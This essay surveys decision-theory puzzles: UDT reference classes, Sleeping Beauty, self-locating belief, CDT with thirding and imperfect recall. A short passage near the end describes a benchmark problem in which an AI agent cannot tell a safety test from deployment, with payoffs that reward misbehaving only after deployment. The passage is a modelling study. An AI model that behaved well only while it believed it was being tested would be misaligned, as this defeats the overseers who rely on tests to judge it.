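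An example from the ethics of rescue supports Meacham's point. Many people think a passer-by may either sacrifice both arms to save a child or refuse. But if she could save two children with the same sacrifice, it seems wrong for her to save only one. Adding the option to save both makes saving only one wrong, even if she ends up saving nobody. This can be explained by the second child's possible complaint that she could have saved him too without losing anything more. In the Catastrophe Button case, nobody could complain that the agent failed to press the button. So even if the principle isn't true in general, someone who violates it in that case still owes an explanation.

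The best one available is probably that the agent doesn't yet know what she will choose. While she is deciding, pressing the button remains possible, so for all she knows she might be person 3. That may justify giving person 3 some weight, but overall averages give her as much as anyone else. Suppose instead that person 3 counts with weight w, and persons 1 and 2 with full weight. B is then better than A as long as

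8 − 1,007w > 6

which holds when w is below about 0.002. If the weight is the agent's own probability of pressing the button, she should choose B unless that probability is at least about one in 500. For a button that nobody wants to press, it should be much lower.

Anyone who accepts the reversal must also accept that other people can control the agent's choices by adding options she will never take. For example, someone who wants her to choose A can install the button. The agent also needs a complete list of what she could do, however absurd, because any act might lead the predictor to put other people in her position. The option of standing on one leg could change how she should choose between A and B if the predictor would respond to that act by waking person 3 in town.

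Striking out unused options before averaging doesn't solve this, because the choice can then depend on which unused option the agent removes first. Suppose person 4 in the four-person case receives 2 under A instead of 1. With all three options available, A scores 2/4 and B and C score 1/4 each, so neither B nor C would be used. If the agent strikes out C first, person 4 is no longer on the list, and B beats A by 1/3 to 0. If she strikes out B first, A beats C by 2/3 to 0.

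## What a fixed class or a policy-level score repairs

Pairwise averages can rank options in a circle, and under overall averages, an option nobody takes can reverse a choice. Both faults arise because who counts towards an option's score depends on which other options the agent is considering. The agent can avoid them by scoring each option independently of the others.

### One number for each option

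The argument takes four steps.

1. Suppose every option on a menu has one number, and the agent ranks the options by their numbers. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, then A's number is lower than B's, B's is lower than C's, and C's is lower than A's. A's number would have to be lower than itself, so the ranking cannot be cyclic.
2. Suppose also that each option keeps its number whatever else is on the menu. If B's number is higher than A's before someone installs a button, it is still higher afterwards. The agent may switch to the new option if it has the highest number of all, but she has no reason to switch from B to A.
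3. Now fix a list of people and a weight for each, and score an option by F(a) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(a), where uᵢ(a) is person i's outcome under a and wᵢ is that person's weight. The formula doesn't mention any other option, so it meets both conditions. An ordinary average over a fixed class is the case in which all the weights are equal.
4. UDT also gives each policy one number, its expected utility by the agent's prior. This meets both conditions too, provided that her utility function ignores the menu.

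The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example of circular preferences that fixed numbers would rule out. A buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally good to her. She therefore finds the red ball in box 3 as good as the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, yet prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2. She could not have these preferences if she gave each ball a fixed number and ranked the boxes by their totals. Pairwise averages allow a similar circle, because a person's outcome can count in one comparison and not in the next.

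For a finite set of options, getting both repairs requires such numbers. If a ranking covers every pair, stays the same on every menu, and contains no circles, even ones that include ties, the agent can number each option by how many others it beats, and the numbers will reproduce her ranking. She doesn't have to get them by adding up people's outcomes, so the argument supports fixed scores in general but not fixed classes in particular.

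The proviso about UDT's utility function is needed because that function can itself depend on which options are available. In McAllister's version, the designer specifies the set of available policies separately from the utility function and from the probabilities of what would follow from each policy. Adding a policy need not change either of them, so the existing scores can stay the same. But the utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and a history with a button on the wall differs from one without. A designer could write a utility function that counts person 3 only in worlds that contain a button, and the reversal would return.

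Step 2 implies what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls property α: an agent who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. Some defenders dismiss counterexamples on the grounds that α applies only when the agent learns nothing new from the change in the menu about how desirable the options are. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences* questions how far anyone can identify such changes without relying on something like α. The Catastrophe Button is a clear case, however, because the agent learns nothing new about A or B from the button.

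### The circle and the button again

In the four-person case, every option scores 1/4 under a fixed class of all four people, so the circle becomes a three-way tie. A and B stay tied if option C is removed, which they don't under overall averages.

A fixed class doesn't always produce a tie. If no payoff in the seven-person Staircase Prediction Problem is negative, the pairwise scores imply that B's payoffs total 2 and C's total 1. Averaged over all seven people, B scores 2/7 and C scores 1/7. Pairwise averages had ranked C above B because they left out the person who gains from B. Including her ranks B above C, which removes the cycle in the rankings.

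In the Catastrophe Button case, the agent chooses B if the class contains only persons 1 and 2, and A if it contains person 3 as well. Neither choice depends on whether the button exists. Three people can form seven non-empty classes. The four that contain person 3 favour A, the other three favour B, and all seven pass both tests.

The same is true of the milder red-room case, where pairwise averages ranked the options in a circle. A fixed class of all 100 people ranks B first, then Z, then A. A class containing only the person in room 1 ranks A first, then B, then Z. Each ranking is consistent, but they differ on whether the agent should gain 100 for herself if that makes everyone else lose 10.

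One way to fix the class without making a moral judgment is to apply overall averages to a menu of everything the agent could physically do. Installing a button would then no longer change the class. But the class would include anyone whom a predictor might put in her position in response to any act, however pointless. A selfish agent would have even less reason to care about most of these people than about person 3.

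### How the four rules compare

Individual averages also pass both tests. An option's score depends only on the people who face the decision if the agent chooses that option, so the score is the same on every menu. In the four-person case, all three options score 0 because nobody who faces the decision receives anything. In the Catastrophe Button case, an agent who follows the rule chooses B with or without the button. But a hitchhiker who follows it refuses to pay. EDT also passes both tests if the menu doesn't affect the agent's conditional probabilities, but an agent who follows it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

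These tests therefore can't establish that an agent should be updateless. They compare options at one time, whereas an updateless agent and an updating one disagree about whether an earlier plan still applies. Individual averages do badly here, since the hitchhiker would pay to bind herself in the desert and then regret it in town. Anyone who rejects the rule for this reason has to defend reflective consistency separately.

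| Rule | Acyclic | Independent of the menu | Defined for empty classes | Pays the imperfect driver | Needs a class from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pairwise averages | No | Yes, for each pair | Unless both are empty | Yes | No |
| Overall averages | Yes | No | Yes, if any option has members | Yes | No |
| Fixed class or UDT's policy score | Yes | Yes, if values ignore the menu | Yes | If those left behind count | Yes |

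Pairwise averages fail when neither option leaves anyone in the agent's position. Suppose a driver who predicts perfectly would abandon both a hitchhiker who planned to refuse to pay and one who planned to pay with forged notes. Nobody with either plan reaches town, so the rule cannot compare the two plans. A fixed class avoids this problem because its members count wherever they end up.

A fixed class doesn't guarantee that the hitchhiker pays. If it contains only the one person the driver would pick up regardless, refusing scores $1,000,000 and paying scores $999,000. Adding one of the 99 people who would die if they refused changes the advice to paying, because refusing then averages $500,000.

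UDT has difficulty imitating individual averages when there is a single hitchhiker. Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and the driver is a perfect predictor in 99 of them and picks everyone up in the other. The formula needs a utility d for the worlds in which she dies. Refusing is better only if

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × d > 999,000

which requires d to be above about 998,990. She would have to think that dying in the desert was only about $1,010 worse than being rescued for nothing.

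If all 100 hitchhikers are in the same world, however, a utility function can rank that world by the average outcome of those who reach town, and under UDT they then refuse. This is an odd utility function to give an agent who chooses a whole policy, because it also applies to what she does in the desert. If the people left behind could share some water to ease their last hours, her policy would give their comfort no weight.

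### Who belongs in the class

*Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that a designer supplies the utility function, and says that translating people's preferences faithfully into that function is a major open problem. Deciding whose outcomes count is part of that problem. Participants in the 2018 discussion suggested several rules for membership in the "reference class", but they sometimes used the term for the people whose decisions are linked and sometimes for those whose outcomes the agent averages. These groups can differ. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an FDT agent treats her twin's choice as varying with hers but cares only about her own money.

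The simplest proposal counts everyone who is in the situation before the choice has any effect, and ignores whatever they observe later. All 100 hitchhikers are in the desert at the start, so they all count, and each would have agreed to this plan before knowing what sort of driver would come. In the Catastrophe Button case, persons 1, 2 and 3 all exist from the start, so the agent chooses A.

The proposal has trouble when a choice creates people. Only the original exists before the Evil Genie makes its prediction. If she alone counts, taking the money scores $1,000,000 and the eggs score −$100, so she takes the money and the genie tortures 999 clones. Avoiding this requires a class that includes everyone who might later exist, and the agent must then assign a value to never existing.

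It is also unclear when a situation begins in ordinary life, which has no opening sentence as a puzzle does. One participant suggested freezing the agent's beliefs at some fixed past moment, which raises the earlier difficulty of choosing a date for the prior. The participant wondered, for example, whether an agent's belief that she is human should be part of her prior or something she has learned. Another asked whether someone who wakes in a green room should count when the agent wakes in a red one that is otherwise identical. Being in the problem also doesn't automatically make someone's outcome count, since Person 3 could be an ape and the agent might care only about humans.

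Another proposal puts agents in the same class if they share all their goals and so rank every outcome the same way. This is a good reason for them to act as one. But if every member has the same utility function, the average is the same no matter how many members the agent counts. The rule therefore decides who belongs to the class only when membership doesn't affect the score. It doesn't help with selfish hitchhikers, because each wants to be the one who survives.

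For selfish agents, the same participant proposed a rule of common ancestry. Two agents are in the same class if both descend from one earlier agent, either by copying or by growing older. The hitchhiker in town descends from the hitchhiker in the desert, and so do the versions of her who might have met a different driver. She therefore pays, even if she doesn't care about strangers in the same position. The Evil Genie's clones descend from the original, so their torture counts. If the three people in the Catastrophe Button case are clones of one person, they form a single class and choose A.

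Semi-clones are harder to assign to a class, because they need not share the agent's goals or origins. If persons 1, 2 and 3 are selfish semi-clones, each forms a class of one. Persons 1 and 2 do better under B, and person 3 does better under A. But the agent doesn't know which of them she is, so she doesn't know which class to use. She could reason that nobody will press the button, that person 3 wakes in town only if person 1 is forecast to press it, and that she must therefore be person 1 or 2. But then she is again using her expected choice to decide who she might be, which a fixed class was supposed to avoid. The participant who proposed the rule was confident that the answer didn't depend on the button if the three were clones, but conceded that the case for UDT was weaker if they were only semi-clones.

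Armstrong found a similar division in work on agents who are unsure which copy they are. A few principles can settle many such problems when the agents are identical, but this approach fails when they are not. Armstrong therefore extended the approach to non-identical agents with an "anthropic decision theory", and defended this theory for the practical gains it allows, not as the ideal theory of rational choice.

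Ancestry also seems a poor guide to what a selfish agent should care about. Suppose someone copied her as a small child and raised the copy in another country, with different tastes and friends. Her class includes that copy but excludes a stranger who has had exactly the copy's later life, though she may find the two equally foreign.

The final proposal puts two people in the same class if a chain of shared goals or common ancestry connects them, so everyone belongs to exactly one class. This is the transitive closure of the two relations, and it can group people who share neither goals nor an ancestor. Suppose Ann and Bea care only about the success of the same charity, Bea and Cara are copies of one person, and Cara has since become selfish. Ann and Cara are then in the same class because each is linked to Bea.

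### Tiny chances of a shared ancestor

A critic objected that the chain could put everybody in one class. Suppose one person goes through the states of mind A1 and then A2, and another goes through B1 and then B2. Each state includes everything the person remembers at the time. In an infinite universe, someone almost certainly goes through A1, forgets it, and then goes through B1. That person's history overlaps with both of the others, so all three belong in the same class. Repeating the argument would eventually link any two people.

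The reply was that even in a large universe, two people who were never copied from a common original are not relatives. This works if ancestry means actual physical history, but the critic was using "ancestor" to mean anyone who was once in a state the agent can't distinguish from her own past, and the reply fails under that definition.

The critic then argued that the linking person need not exist. UDT takes account of unlikely possibilities, and an agent's prior will usually give some probability to strange stories about her past. If any chance of a common ancestor were enough, a one-in-a-billion story could bring a stranger fully into her class. Suppose she can give up $100 so that a stranger receives $10,000. With the stranger in her class, their average gain is $4,950 if she gives up the money and zero if she keeps it, so she would give it up because of a story that is almost certainly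 false.

The proposer answered that the common ancestor had to be certain, and admitted that this made the agent's choice change abruptly. She would give up the $100 for someone who was certainly her clone, but keep it if the other person was 99% likely to be her clone and otherwise a lookalike.

That jump could reverse UDT's own advice to pay. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance, with false memories. Someone facing Omega's demand after the coin has landed tails can't completely rule out being such a brain, created a moment ago with the belief that the coin landed tails. She would then share no ancestor with the person who would have received $10,000 on heads, and on the strict reading of the rule she should refuse to pay. The proposer defended the rule as a tool for simplified problems whose descriptions make ancestry certain. For other problems, the agent could weight people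 by the probability that they are related to her, but she would then be choosing weights instead of sorting people into classes.

### When there is more than one class

The same participant accepted that UDT doesn't cover problems in which the people belong to several classes. Each class is then a separate player with its own aims, so the problem calls for game theory instead of decision theory. Standard expected utility theory is similarly limited, since it doesn't cover agents who forget what they have done and return to an earlier state of mind. The critic replied that nobody seemed to have stated UDT's limit before. The limit is also severe, because hardly any real problem is certain to involve only one class.

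*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* gives a reason for drawing the boundary at shared goals. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own policy. If all the players share a utility function and follow the policies that together maximize its expected value, none can gain by deviating, because any gain for her would be a gain for all. A player can then follow UDT without proving anything about how the others think, since none of them has a motive to cheat her. The prisoner's dilemma falls outside this boundary because the players value the same outcome differently.

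Even when people share goals, each person needs some reason to expect the others to aim for the best combination of choices. In Psy-Kosh's case, the million people do best if they all plan to say "tails". But if 999,999 of them plan to say "heads", the remaining person has a 0.001 chance of success by joining them and about a one in a million chance by saying "tails" alone. That person should then say "heads", even though everyone planning to say "heads" is a much worse equilibrium.

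When the ten sleepers have separate goals, all pressing the first button is not a Nash equilibrium. Each would expect −0.1, but if one sleeper could change her choice alone, pressing the second button would be worth 0.1 to her, because she would get a candy bar if woken first and sleep through the experiment otherwise. More generally, if k of the other nine press the second button, pressing it is worth 0.1 − k/10 to her, and pressing the first is always worth −0.1. It is an equilibrium for exactly two people to press the second button. Those two expect 0 and the other eight expect −0.1, so nobody does worse than when all ten press the first. But there are 45 possible pairs, and ten people who reason alike have no way to pick one.

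A membership rule that lets a minority count itself as a separate class can also make the minority better off and the majority worse off. Suppose people meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and cannot tell which class an opponent belongs to. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If everyone belongs to one class, they all cooperate and receive 2. Now suppose 20% form a class of their own, and each class chooses the policy that is best for its members. The larger class still cooperates, because its members mostly meet one another and average 1.6, instead of the 1 they would get by defecting. The smaller class defects, and its members average 2.6.

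Game theory may not settle how several updateless classes should deal with one another. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski considers the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A UDT agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent who reacts to that commitment will swerve. But two UDT agents must choose before learning anything about each other, so both may commit to driving straight. Demski compares this to people trying to agree on fair rules by imagining they know nothing about themselves. A single agent can use one prior for all her copies, but separate agents who set aside what they have learned have no reason to arrive at the same prior. Demski suspects that they would need to learn about one another to coordinate, but an updateless agent is designed to choose its policy without such learning.

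In the Catastrophe Button case, treating the classes as players gives a definite answer, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks person 3 should count. Suppose persons 1 and 2 are clones and person 3 is a stranger. Only person 1's choice affects what anyone receives, so person 3 has nothing to bargain with, and persons 1 and 2 choose B at her expense.

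## Weighting copies and believing one might be one of them

People can agree on who belongs to a reference class and still disagree about how much each member counts. Suppose an event E has probability 1/4. If it happens, a machine makes eight extra copies of the agent, and otherwise it makes none. The agent and any copies then wake in identical rooms without knowing whether E happened. Each chooses to receive a dollar either only if E happened or only if it did not, and they all make the same choice.

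Adding up the dollars that everyone would receive gives

Dollar if E = 1/4 × 9 = 2.25

Dollar if not E = 3/4 × 1 = 0.75

Averaging within each world first gives

Dollar if E = 1/4 × 1 = 0.25

Dollar if not E = 3/4 × 1 = 0.75

Summing and averaging over the same class favor different choices. Both give each option a number that doesn't depend on which other options are available, so neither produces cyclic preferences or lets unchosen options affect how the rest are ranked. If the class consists of all nine people who might exist, the sum gives each of them the same weight in every world. The average gives the original nine times as much weight when she is alone as when she has eight copies. UDT works with either method, because the weights are part of the utility function.

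Summing and averaging both become awkward when there are many copies. If E creates a million of them, an agent who sums will bet on E even if its probability is only two in a million. An agent who averages ignores the number of copies, so she will bet against E when its probability is 49%, giving up about 490,000 expected dollars across all the copies to gain about 50 cents.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

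Perhaps the agent could settle the matter by asking how likely it is that E happened, now that she is awake. Her answer depends on how she forms self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which person or copy she is, or what moment it is, given what the world is like. There are two main rules.

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probability of each world. She then treats herself as a random pick from the members of her reference class who exist in that world.
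- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from everyone who might exist. A world therefore gains probability in proportion to how many such people it contains.

SSA leaves the probability of E at 1/4. SIA raises it to

(1/4 × 9) / (1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1) = 3/4

If she counts only the dollar she herself will receive, she bets on E under SIA and against it under SSA. The odds are three to one in each case, as they were for the sum and the average.

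The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday, tosses a fair coin and wakes her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, the experimenter gives her a drug that erases Monday from her memory and wakes her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, while SIA gives it 1/3 because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. People who accept the first answer are called halfers, and people who accept the second are called thirders.

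*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why the halfer and thirder answers both seem unsatisfactory. Beauty knew she would wake whatever happened, so it seems that the probability of heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. It also seems that this probability should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. Ordinary updating doesn't allow both. A halfer who learns that it is Monday moves to 2/3, and a thirder who ends at 1/2 must have started at 1/3.

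Philosophers are still arguing about this. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, and she lowers it when she learns that the experimenter has woken her today. For instance, if she thinks all four combinations of coin and day are equally likely while she dreams, waking rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3.

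Even with a settled answer, Beauty would not know how to bet. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that costs $40 and pays $100 on heads, which Beauty can take each time she wakes. If she takes it, she gains $60 on heads and loses $40 on each of two days on tails. EDT counts both losses because whatever she does now she will also do on the other day. CDT counts only the current bet. The table shows what accepting is worth.

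| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Heads at 1/2 | $10 | −$10 |
| Heads at 1/3 | −$6.67 | −$33.33 |

On Sunday, a plan to accept is worth ½ × $60 − ½ × $80, or −$10, so only a halfer who follows CDT makes a mistake at this price. Judged from Sunday, Beauty should pay up to $33.33 for the bet. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both have this limit, but a halfer who follows CDT would pay up to $50. A thirder who follows EDT would pay only up to $20, because she counts the second tails bet once in her probabilities and again in her payoffs. She therefore makes a mistake at prices between $20 and $33.33, where she refuses a bet she should accept.

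*Beauty and the Bets* maintains that halfers and thirders should bet at the same odds once they know how often the bet pays. Those odds are 1 to 1 if it pays once per experiment and 1 to 2 if it pays at every awakening. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) objects to the usual assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected payoff of her bets. It argues that if she maximizes the growth of her wealth instead, thirding is the best basis for her bets. This is useful advice for someone who stakes part of her wealth at each awakening. But tails counts double in that calculation because she bets twice when it comes up, so a halfer who takes the second bet into account can reach the same stakes.

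### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. His anthropic decision theory uses only what halfers and thirders agree on: the ordinary probability of each world, the agent's values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. He describes it as a version of UDT and FDT for agents who don't know which copy they are.

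Suppose that at each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total welfare of all her copies, her plan to buy is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2

so she buys at any price below £2/3, as a thirder with CDT would. If she treats the two awakenings as separate people and cares about their average welfare, the plan is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

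and she buys only below £1/2, as a halfer with CDT would.

Selfish agents divide in the same way. Armstrong shows this with two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and on heads only one does, with equal chances for each. The three possible worlds contain only Beauty (probability 1/4), only Snow White (1/4) or both (1/2). Neither woman cares about the other when both exist. Selfish agents divide over how Beauty should value the world that contains only Snow White.

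| What Beauty cares about | Only Beauty exists | Only Snow White exists | Both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own physical life | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Whoever has her psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

The same split appears in the nine-room case. If Beauty is one of nine labelled people and cares only about her own body, the dollar for E is worth 1/4 to her. The other dollar is worth only 3/4 × 1/9, or 1/12, because she would probably not be the one person who exists. If she instead identifies with whoever exists when there is only one person, the two dollars are worth 1/4 and 3/4. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't determine which dollar she should choose.

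Average welfare also depends on who else is in the average. If Beauty cares about n other people as well as her copies, her highest price for the coupon is

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

The price is £0.50 when there is nobody else, about £0.57 with one other person and about £0.66 with a hundred. Armstrong points out that SSA has a similar problem, because enlarging the reference class changes the agent's probabilities and eventually brings them close to SIA's.

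These results rest on three principles. The first is that an agent can commit her later selves to a plan if they remember it and share her preferences. The second is that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same. The third is that agents who face the same linked decisions with the same payoffs should decide alike. Only the selfish cases need the third principle, and a causal theorist can object that it tacitly relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that selfish agents could treat the principle as a deal that they would all want everyone to keep. That gives them a reason to want everyone to adopt it, but a causal theorist can still ask why an agent should keep to it once the others have chosen.

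For agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a self-confirming linking as a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they both believe it. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect and the belief is false. An anthropic decision theorist accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same. Suppose each of two agents has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at five pence more than its face value. They can safely assume that they will decide alike, except when the price is between £2/3 and five pence above it. In that range, the assumption could lead one of them to buy and the other to refuse. Agents who differ more than this may also disagree about how to share the gains, and the theory can't determine what they should do without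 an agreed method of division.

Anthropic decision theory thus turns the disagreement about weights into a disagreement about values. It gives a definite answer to anyone who knows whether she cares about the total or the average, but it offers no way to settle that choice from the facts about her situation.

### One-boxing to help the real agent

Self-locating beliefs can change CDT's advice even when nobody offers a bet on a coin. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the possibility that the agent in Newcomb's problem is herself the predictor's simulation. A simulated agent who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. A real agent who takes one box loses $1,000. If she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and wants the real agent to have the money, one-boxing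 gains

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

Now suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time because it first tosses a coin. On heads, it fills or empties box B at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. This is a Sleeping Beauty problem, since the agent decides once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder gives equal probability to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation. She therefore has a 1/3 chance of being simulated, and for her, one-boxing gains

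⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

This is the gain from a single decision, and on average there are 1.5 decisions. Multiplying the two gives $499,000. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, so the difference is also $499,000. The match holds at any accuracy R above one half. The predictor then has to run a simulation with probability 2R − 1, there are 2R decisions on average, and the thirder's gain multiplied by 2R is

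(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

A thirder who follows CDT therefore takes one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005, exactly as an EDT agent does.

This match fails for a halfer, who gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between the real and the simulated agent, so her chance of being simulated is 1/4. Her gain from one-boxing is $249,250, and multiplying by 1.5 gives $373,875 instead of $499,000. She still takes one box with these prizes, but she would take both if the sure prize were $400,000. In advance, one-boxing would then be worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. The thirder's gain from one-boxing would be ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000, or about $66,667, so she would take one box. The halfer's would be ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000, or −$50,000.

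### Imperfect recall

The match between thirding and the best plan was known before it was applied to Newcomb's problem. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version in 1997 in work on imperfect recall, where a player forgets something she once knew. Their best-known example is an absent-minded driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use a version with three identical exits. Leaving at the first or second pays nothing, leaving at the third pays 10, and driving past all three pays 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so the only thing he can plan is a probability c of driving on at each. The plan is worth

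U(c) = 10c²(1 − c) + c³

Always driving on is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0. The best plan, worth about 1.83, is to drive on with probability 20/27 (about 0.74). Economists call such a plan ex ante optimal because it has the highest expected utility judged before the driver observes anything.

Suppose he has adopted this plan and now sees an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit, and reaches the second with probability 0.74 and the third with probability 0.55. Under thirding, his beliefs about which exit he is at are proportional to these probabilities, giving about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. If he expects to follow the plan at the other exits, driving on now rather than leaving gains 2.47 at the first, gains 3.33 at the second and loses 9 at the third. Weighted by his beliefs, these add up to zero, so leaving and driving on are equally good and he has no causal reason to depart from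 the plan.

The gain from changing one decision, averaged over where the driver might be and multiplied by the expected number of decisions, equals the rate at which the plan's value changes as he shifts it slightly towards that action. No small change improves the best plan, so no single deviation from it looks attractive. Cooper and colleagues say that CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it never has a causal reason to do otherwise. By Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, CDT with thirding permits every ex ante optimal policy, provided that everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of her.

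CDT permits the best policy, but it may permit others too. For example, it permits a driver to always leave at the first exit, which gets him nothing. If he drives on just this once, he expects to leave at the second exit, where he still gets nothing, so he sees no reason to change.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every instance of the agent takes one box with probability p, the chance that she is real is 1/4, and one-boxing gains her

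¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the chance that the other two simulations disagree, which is the only case in which her choice changes the majority. The gain is zero when p is about 0.99983, so at that value she has no reason to change, and on average she receives eight cents more than she would by always taking one box. Neal takes this as evidence that the real and simulated agents are not simply one person who must always make one choice.

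But CDT also permits her to take both boxes every time. If she is sure that all the other instances will two-box, then p is 0 and she can never change the majority. Taking both boxes costs her nothing if she is simulated and gains her $1,000 if she is real. An agent who settles on this policy leaves with $1,000. She could add a rule to adopt the permitted policy worth the most, but she would then be comparing whole policies in advance, as a UDT agent does.

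### Dependence without exact copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the theorem extends when other people and machines respond to the agent's policy without copying her. In their model, the agent chooses a probability for each action, and a function maps these probabilities to the behavior of each dependent process. The results depend on the shape of this function.

| How the other process responds | What they prove |
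|---|---|
| As if it looked at a fixed number of the agent's actions and then chose | A model with simulations fits exactly, and CDT with thirding permits every best policy |
| Continuously, with no jumps | Simulation models can come as close as one likes, and some of the policies CDT permits in them approach the best ones |
| Differentiably, with a definite slope everywhere | There are self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits every best policy |
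| With jumps | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT permit the best policy |

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

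F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3

This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore suppose that she is one of seven instances, six of them inside Theodora. CDT with thirding then permits three policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best available, worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst she can do, worth about 1.68. At that probability, her two actions look equally good to her, so she sees no reason to change it, although either raising or lowering it would make her better off.

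In a second version, a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of choosing at random, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each awakening with the square root of that probability. No fixed number of simulations produces a square root, but the function has a slope everywhere, so the third result applies. Cooper and colleagues weight each process by how strongly it responds to the agent's policy. Dorothea then has a 1/6 probability of being herself and a 5/6 probability of being Theodora at one of the awakenings. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.6. The overall expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so always cooperating is the only policy CDT permits.

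A probability of 5/6 of being Theodora is hard to see as an ordinary belief. Dorothea didn't get it from evidence about where she is, and other weights would have worked just as well. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but they require that the beliefs not depend on the payoffs. Without that restriction, anyone could justify any act by choosing convenient beliefs.

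The impossibility result also covers only beliefs that give some probability to being any exact copy who might exist, and that treat choosing an act as making the copy more likely to choose it. It excludes beliefs that give probability to situations that can't arise. A predictor who fills box B only if the agent is certain to take one box creates a jump, because even the smallest chance of two-boxing leaves the box empty. The theorem shows that no general method can handle all such predictors, not that every one of them causes trouble. All the positive results also assume that each process randomizes afresh every time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

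Two features of the model limit its use to a causal theorist. First, the agent must be willing to think she might be someone whose observations differ from hers. If the twins wear shoes of different colours and Dorothea looks down, she knows which twin she is, and CDT can again fail to permit the best policy. Second, the model uses an evidential standard for the best policy. It ranks policies by what the agent expects given that she follows them, regardless of why the other process matches her policy. If a predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist planning at any later date would two-box, but the best policy in the model is to take one box. Someone who rejects EDT because of the smoking lesion will have the same objection to this model.

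### Finding good policies by computer

Only small examples of these problems are practical to solve by hand. Tewolde and colleagues built the first benchmark for decisions with imperfect recall, and tested several algorithms on 61 problems, the largest with millions of possible situations. Some problems were random, and some involved searching for suitable candidates while forgetting the unsuitable ones to protect their privacy. Others involved an AI agent that can't tell whether it is in a safety test or in real use. Such an agent faces the same problem as the absent-minded driver if it will be tested twice and then deployed, and scores 0 for misbehaving in a test, 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well throughout.

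Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problems grow. A leading commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on only 28% of the benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues therefore searched for policies that CDT with thirding permits, which are much easier to find. Regret matching algorithms, which shift towards actions that would have done better so far, were usually much faster than standard methods and often found better policies.

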